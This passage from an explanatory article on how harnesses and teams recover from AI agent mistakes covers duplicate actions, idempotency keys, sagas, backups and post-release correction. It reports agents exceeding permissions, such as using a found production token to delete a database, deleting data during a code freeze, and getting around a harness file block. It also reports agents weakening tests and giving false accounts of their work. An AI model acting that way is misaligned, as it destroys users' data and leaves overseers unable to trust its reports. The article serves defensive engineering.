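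To prevent this, the harness records every completed effect and checks the record before acting again. If the agent proposes the transfer a second time, the harness finds the first one in the record and returns the bank's original reply without contacting the bank. The harness must keep this record separate from the saved state, because restoring the agent would otherwise erase the entry for the transfer.

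Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model to decide whether a new request repeats an old one. The model would compare the amount and the recipient and ignore details such as the reference number. If the amount or recipient differs, the software would block the request until someone confirms that the agent should change course. They have not yet tested this design, and the model could make mistakes, such as treating two genuine $500 payments to Bob as one. Saving the exact request before sending it, then reusing it after a crash, would be more reliable.

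### One identifier for each action

A crash can also happen after the bank makes the transfer but before the harness records it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied uncertain cases like this in 25,930 runs with simulated services and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually looked up the result before trying again, and created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they created duplicates in 56% of runs. The agent looked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again still created a duplicate.

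Checking can't fully solve this, because an agent that finds no transfer can't tell whether its request was lost or is just late. If it would eventually try again after a lost request, it will also try again after one that is late enough. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays could last up to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking led to the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 minutes on average.

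Duplicates were less common when a service offered no way to look up past actions (13% of runs) than when its records were slow to update (31%). Without a record to consult, the models usually asked a person.

A much better solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness sends with the request. The service acts only once for each key and returns the original result for any repeat request. When Li let every service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the test with long delays, keys that the harness attached automatically gave the right result in 94% of runs. These runs took a minute and a half on average.

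An agent that repeats a request has to use the same key. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with their original key led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, once by adding "retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates. The harness should therefore create the key itself, save it before the first attempt and replace any other key that the model supplies. It should also check the outcome, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

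In the address job, each email could have a key made from the job, the customer and the message, such as "address-change, customer 4127, notice 1". After a crash, the harness can resend any message that may not have been sent, using the same key so that the mail service can block duplicates. A key based only on the customer and the text would also block a reminder that the company meant to send twice. If the mail service doesn't recognize keys, the harness should leave the uncertain messages on hold and ask a person.

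Preventing duplicates can also leave an action undone. Mohammadi and colleagues crashed Atomix at four points around an action, 50 times at each point. They found no duplicates, but in the 100 trials where the crash came before the action, the action never took place. After a restart, the harness should also look for actions it recorded as planned but never finished.

The migration can avoid most of this uncertainty if it runs as a single database transaction. The script can add the line "migration 7c41 completed" in the same transaction that moves the addresses, so the database keeps both or neither. After a crash, the harness waits until the database has ended the interrupted transaction and then looks for that line. If the line is there, the migration is done. Otherwise, the harness has to ask the administrator again, because under the rule in *Beyond Approved Actions* each approval covers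 one attempt and is used up even if that attempt crashes.

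## How each stage fails and recovers

An action may still be wrong even if the agent holds it back, gets approval for it and runs it exactly once. In the address job, someone might notice the missing flat numbers at any point between the plan and the customer email. Recovery differs at each stage, and each recovery leaves something unrepaired that the review at the next checkpoint should cover.

### Planning

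A plan usually fails because of an unstated assumption. The plan for the address job assumes that every address fits on one line, but nobody wrote that down, so the first sign of trouble may be a fix that doesn't hold. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) reconstructs eight incidents in which a team and its agent worked on a production database. Five began with a false start, and in a sixth the first fix only eased the symptom. Eight incidents from one team can't establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that a first diagnosis is a poor basis for an irreversible action.

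When a wrong hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, the agent needs new evidence, such as a count of the addresses that have a second line. A hypothesis may also contradict something already in the session, which the study calls a fabrication. More data won't help with a fabrication, because the agent already had the answer. A rule or a second model that compares the plan with the recorded evidence has a better chance of catching it.

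To recover, the agent drops the false assumption, finds the steps that relied on it and replans them. For the addresses, the new plan adds a second line to the table and to the copying step, while the work on the website's address page can stay as it is.

The old assumption may survive in the agent's notes, though. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence if the agent's memory search favors the summary. The 435 works it surveys focus more on storing and retrieving such records than on recovering from bad ones.

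*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works in cycles of exploring, running code and checking the result. If a cycle fails its check, the software keeps that cycle's notes and file changes out of the agent's memory and workspace, but gives the next attempt the feedback from the check. Without that feedback, the agent may repeat the failure. One line may be enough, such as "Copying only the first line of each address loses data." The agent did 10.6% better than existing agents on the paper's benchmarks, but that figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of discarding failed attempts.

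Replanning can't recover the time already spent or undo what the agent did under the old plan, such as telling a colleague that the change would be ready on Friday. At the plan checkpoint, the agent should therefore list its assumptions as well as its steps, with evidence for each assumption. The assumption that every address has one line would need a query on the live data, which in the earlier example would have found 1,840 exceptions.

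### Building

While the agent builds, the typical failure is a damaged file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers traced the reports to three causes:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
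|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 (58%) | A user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code |
| The harness | 218 (75%) | The harness stops an agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, but the agent can still read it with a typed command |
| The user's review | 105 (36%) | The approval prompt names a routine setup script and doesn't show what the script will do |

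Many reports have more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In most reports where user review was a cause, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

The agent cannot be relied on to report the damage. In 68% of the reports that record its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, for example by making up test results. Users mostly noticed the damage at once, but in 10% of the reports where the timing is known, they found out only later.

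Among the reports that state whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, often with Git, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. The share with permanent loss is probably lower among all accidents, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a bad edit they reversed in a minute.

Git can restore only the files that someone has set it to track. It misses files outside the project and files the user has set it to ignore, which often include passwords and large data files. The agent can also delete Git's history, because the history is stored in an ordinary folder.

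As a remedy, the researchers built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. It holds back every file change until the user accepts it, much as Cordon does for a whole task. By default, it also saves a version after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can go back one version if it sees an unexpected deletion. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens files in sensitive places.

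Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, they took the changes to be part of the job, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less often with YoloFS. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't hold back a change to a remote database.

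### When a colleague has edited the same file

Restoring a saved version can also undo good changes made since. Suppose the agent damages a file at ten o'clock, a colleague corrects another paragraph at eleven, and the agent restores the old version at noon. This removes both the damage and the colleague's correction.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of restoring a text file after an agent's edit. All three worked when nobody had touched the file since. They differed when a colleague had:

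| Method | The colleague edited another paragraph | The colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Leaves the file alone |

The merge compares the copy saved before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current file. If both sets of changes fall on the same line, a person has to decide which words to keep. Each method behaved the same way with all four versions of the test file. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases themselves, and the colleague had always finished before the restoration began, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur or what happens when two people write at once.

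Before the merge into the shared code, the checkpoint should require a list of every file the agent changed, including those outside the project. For each file the agent restored, the list should also show whether anyone else had edited it in the meantime.

### Testing

A test does the most harm when it passes a bad change. A test of the address conversion might count 10,000 addresses before and after, and report success even if some of them are wrong. The agent may also have weakened the test, as some agents in the file-damage reports did when they changed a test's conditions instead of fixing the code. The fault may go unnoticed until a parcel comes back.

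If someone finds the fault in time, recovery is simple. The agent discards the copied database, adds a test that fails with the old script, fixes the script and runs everything again. This works only if the test environment was separate enough from production to be safe and similar enough for the results to be informative.

Separation often fails because the two environments share a server or a password. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small language models tasks in a simulated shop with test and production data. On one system, Valkey, both sets of data sat on the same server in numbered compartments, and every connection started in the production compartment. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent losses, the agent meant to empty the test data but emptied the production data. The researchers chose this layout, so the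 result is weak evidence of how often this happens on other systems, but a company could easily choose the same layout.

Kaya and colleagues also describe a real case from April 2026, in which a coding agent at the company PocketOS had trouble with its credentials during a task in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Telling an agent to touch only test data gives little protection if it can find credentials for production.

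The test must also resemble production closely enough. As with a canary release, a small random sample can easily miss the unusual addresses. A full copy avoids this, provided someone has disconnected the mail service. Even a small difference in software can matter. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored the unsaved text in an ordinary text box, but Safari left the box empty.

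Fixing the test doesn't correct earlier decisions based on it. If it only ever counted addresses, someone should recheck the other changes it passed. At the next checkpoint, the reviewer should ask what production contains that the test didn't, and whether the agent changed the test. The reviewer could also ask for proof that the test can fail. An engineer can get this by making the script drop a line and confirming that the test fails.

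### After the merge

A faulty merge often shows up in someone else's work, for instance when a colleague's tests start failing. Git can undo the agent's latest saved version by moving the branch back one version. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, this worked as long as the agent's version was still the latest. Once a colleague had saved another version on top, moving back one version took the colleague's version off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Checking whether the agent's version was still the latest prevented this mistake, but if it wasn't, someone had to find another way to undo the agent's change.

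If the agent had saved its version while merging two branches, the command restored the files but not Git's markers for the unfinished merge. Git would then record the next version as an ordinary edit, with no link to the second branch.

On a shared branch, adding a new version that reverses the faulty lines is safer because it leaves colleagues' versions in place. But reversing the lines can break work that relies on them, such as a colleague's label-printing code that reads the new address format. The checkpoint before the migration should therefore include checking what others have merged since the tests and whether the migration script still passes with those changes.

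### Compensation in reverse order

Once a change reaches production, other systems may start to use it before the job is finished. The company can treat such a job as a saga, a series of separately committed steps, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in *SAGAS* (1987). If a step fails, the actions that compensate for the completed steps normally run in reverse order, because later steps may rely on earlier ones.

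Suppose the company releases the address change in four steps, since the courier's system belongs to another firm and can't take part in a single database transaction:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the new table and copy the addresses into it | Delete the new table |
| 2 | Switch the website to the new table | Switch the website back to the old column |
| 3 | Tell the courier to read addresses from the new table | Tell the courier to read the old column again |
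| 4 | Delete the old column | Restore the column from a backup |

The first three steps succeed, but the database rejects the fourth because a billing report still uses the old column. The company decides to undo the whole change. It has to reverse the courier step first, then switch the website back, and delete the new table last. If it deleted the table first, the website and the courier would both look up addresses that no longer exist.

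Now suppose the courier's system rejects the request and keeps reading the new table. A program that continued anyway would switch the website back and delete the table, leaving the courier without addresses the next morning. The design in *Mnemosyne* (2026) rejects a compensation that would withdraw something a record depends on while leaving that record in force. Under that rule, the new table would stay for as long as the courier needs it. The website should also stay on the new table, because otherwise customers' changes would go into a column that the courier no longer reads.

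The best response is to stop. The first three steps are in place, the old column is intact, and the website and the courier look for addresses in the same place. The company can run like this for a while. It can ask the courier again later, or repair the billing report and finish the release. Reverse order made this possible because nothing the courier relied on had been removed yet.

The courier may also have accepted the request even though its reply was lost. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a compensation can end in the same uncertainty as the action it was meant to repair. Before doing anything else, the harness should find out which addresses the courier is reading. Evidence on how well agents handle this is scarce. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a set of recovery tests,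 lists a fault during compensation as one of five points where a job can break, but its experiments cover only three of the five, not including this one.

Even if every compensation succeeds, customers may lose data. Some will have saved a second address after the website switched over, and deleting the new table would erase it. Waghmare and Sufi saw this happen in SQLite, where deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so comparing it with the starting state would not have revealed the loss.

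SQLite also made each update permanent before the tool replied, so a rollback command sent afterwards had nothing to undo. Reversal did work when the harness saved the old value before the update and later restored it only if the row hadn't changed since. This preserved any later changes to that row or to others.

### Who writes the compensation

It is risky for an agent to wait until something has gone wrong to work out how to reverse an action, because it may guess wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find the compensating action and the details needed to run it, because the model may make them up. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC recommends running critical tasks as ordinary scripts that also write an "undo file" describing the original state or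 the exact steps that restore it.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a policy that allows an action under some condition also authorizes its compensation (the steps that reverse it) if the condition later stops being true. This saves time in an emergency, but whoever approves the action also approves its reversal, perhaps without having seen it. An approval request should therefore show both. According to the paper, reversing one agent's work may also require coordination with other agents that have used the same data.

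The checkpoint before the customer email should verify which steps are still in effect. "The release succeeded" could be accurate about the first three steps, but the email would still be wrong if the company was about to withdraw them.

### Backups that nobody has tried

The compensation for step 4 depends on a backup, and an agent may be wrong about whether a backup can help. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building with it, despite a declared code freeze. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database that the rollback did work.

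Accounts differ slightly on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the platform's "checkpoints" (saved copies) had reversed the mistake. The spokesperson said the agent had hallucinated, and that Replit now makes it search the company's documentation before it answers such questions. Replit also separated development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

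Replit's manual page *Data recovery* now describes how to restore a development database to a saved copy and a production database to an earlier point in time. On the Core plan, the production history covers seven days, so a customer who notices a fault on the eighth day can't restore the database to a point before the fault.

Lemkin's agent wrongly said that the data couldn't be restored, which could have led someone to waste days rebuilding it. Wrongly saying that a backup exists is more dangerous, because someone may approve a deletion on that basis. Kaya and colleagues describe how easily a backup can disappear along with the original. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that removes cloud infrastructure, using an outdated record of what was there. It deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later because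 Amazon's support team had an internal copy. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume as the database, so the hosting provider had to use its own backups. In all three cases, the data survived in a place the agent couldn't reach.

Kaya and colleagues wrote a library of 22 mistakes, ran them by script on four databases, and then tried to recover. With a working backup that met the minimum each vendor describes, they recovered every protected row, meaning the marked records they used to detect losses. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created remained after the recovery. Someone who restores data after an incident should therefore also check who has access to it.

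Without prepared backups, recovery depended on what each database keeps by default. The share of agent trials with permanent losses ranged from none of 432 on Cassandra, which saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The researchers had purged MySQL's change log, so an ordinary MySQL server might have recovered more. In 215 of the 392 trials with losses, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Some of these agents had been told to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on it.

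The agents' reports were a weak guide to the damage here too. In at least a fifth of the harmful trials, Kaya and colleagues found no usable report, usually because the agent had used up its turns before writing one. So whoever repairs the database needs the harness's record of what ran.

A company should test the recovery before the workflow reaches the checkpoint and show the reviewer the result. The reviewer needs to know how long the recovery took, who is allowed to do it, what it would erase, and whether the agent's account can delete the backup. A six-hour recovery may be fine for a newsletter archive but unacceptable for a shop.

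### After publication

The harness cannot undo a message after it has gone out. Readers usually discover the failure, for example when a customer replies that the email contains someone else's address. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that posted its results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen the method and used it.

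Once an email has been sent, the company can only correct the message, notify the people affected and limit how far the information spreads. Suppose the mail service has sent 4,000 of the 10,000 customer emails when someone notices the mistake. The harness should first stop the other 6,000. The company can then send a correction to the 4,000 recipients and tell any customer whose address the email exposed. It can ask recipients to delete the message, but it can't confirm that they have. If the message contained a password, the company can change it so that the leaked one no longer works.

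*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a guide for rating how well an agent deals with harm. When the harm can't be reversed, a good outcome means documenting the extent of the damage, explaining it clearly to the user, taking steps to prevent a repeat, and securing the remaining systems and data. The agent should also save the relevant logs before they are overwritten. In the address job, those logs would show which 4,000 customers need the correction.

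A correction is another irreversible message, so it needs its own checkpoint, even if it feels urgent. The reviewer should check that it goes only to people who received the first email, repeats no private information, and is true. For example, someone must finish restoring the addresses before an email saying "we have restored your full address" goes out.

### Choosing a way to recover

An agent that does a job well may still recover badly. Sah and colleagues tested how two small Llama models handle a fault in which an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. The models succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault. In the matching runs with the fault, they recovered only 46.7% of the time, even though they had just shown that they could do the job. Newer commercial models showed a similar gap.

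The best response also depended on how far the action had got. The recovery methods performed about equally when the fault came before anything had changed, but all the methods tested failed on jobs with several parts when it came partway through a change. The harness should therefore stop the agent and find out what has changed before it chooses how to recover.

It may not be able to find out everything. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by listing every state that fits the evidence and ruling out any action that would break a rule in even one of them. Probabilities help to choose among the remaining actions but can't bring back one already ruled out. In the courier example, deleting the new table would do harm if the courier was still reading it, so the company should leave the table alone even if it is 95% sure the courier has switched.

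Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated jobs with two language models. The models reached a confirmed completion in 30 of 58 cases with advice from a planning program, and in 9 of 58 when they had only the evidence. The harness blocked unsafe actions in both versions. But when programs made the decisions without a language model, the planner completed 28 of 37 cases, exactly as many as three simpler methods. The programs also knew every possible outcome and delay in advance, which a real harness rarely does. For most teams, a short set of fixed rules is probably a sensible start:

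- **Retry** if the action had no effect, or if the service recognizes repeats, and the cause was temporary. A dropped connection qualifies. A script that loses flat numbers will lose them again.
- **Roll back** if the saved state is complete, someone has practiced restoring it, and nobody has added anything since that the company needs to keep.
- **Compensate** if nobody can erase the effect but a known action offsets it at an acceptable cost, and nothing still in use depends on it.
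- **Continue with a fix** if going back would destroy more than the fault did, the team understands the fault, and the missing data still exists somewhere.
- **Hand over to a person** if the outcome remains unknown, a compensation has failed, the agent lacks the necessary permission, or every option harms someone. The person needs to know what has happened, what is uncertain, and when each option will run out.

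One incident may need several of these recovery methods. Suppose the faulty migration runs at 17:00 and the administrator notices the missing flat numbers at 18:00. Retrying would repeat the fault, and restoring the 13:00 backup over the live database would erase five hours of orders, about 200. A better repair is to restore the backup on a separate machine and copy the second address lines into the live table, but only for customers whose address hasn't otherwise changed since 13:00. A person should contact the few customers who edited their address after the backup, because it may not contain their current flat number. If parcels have already left with an incomplete address, the company can compensate those customers by paying for a second delivery. The repair script also changes production data, so the agent should test it on a copy and wait for the administrator's approval before running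 it on the live table.
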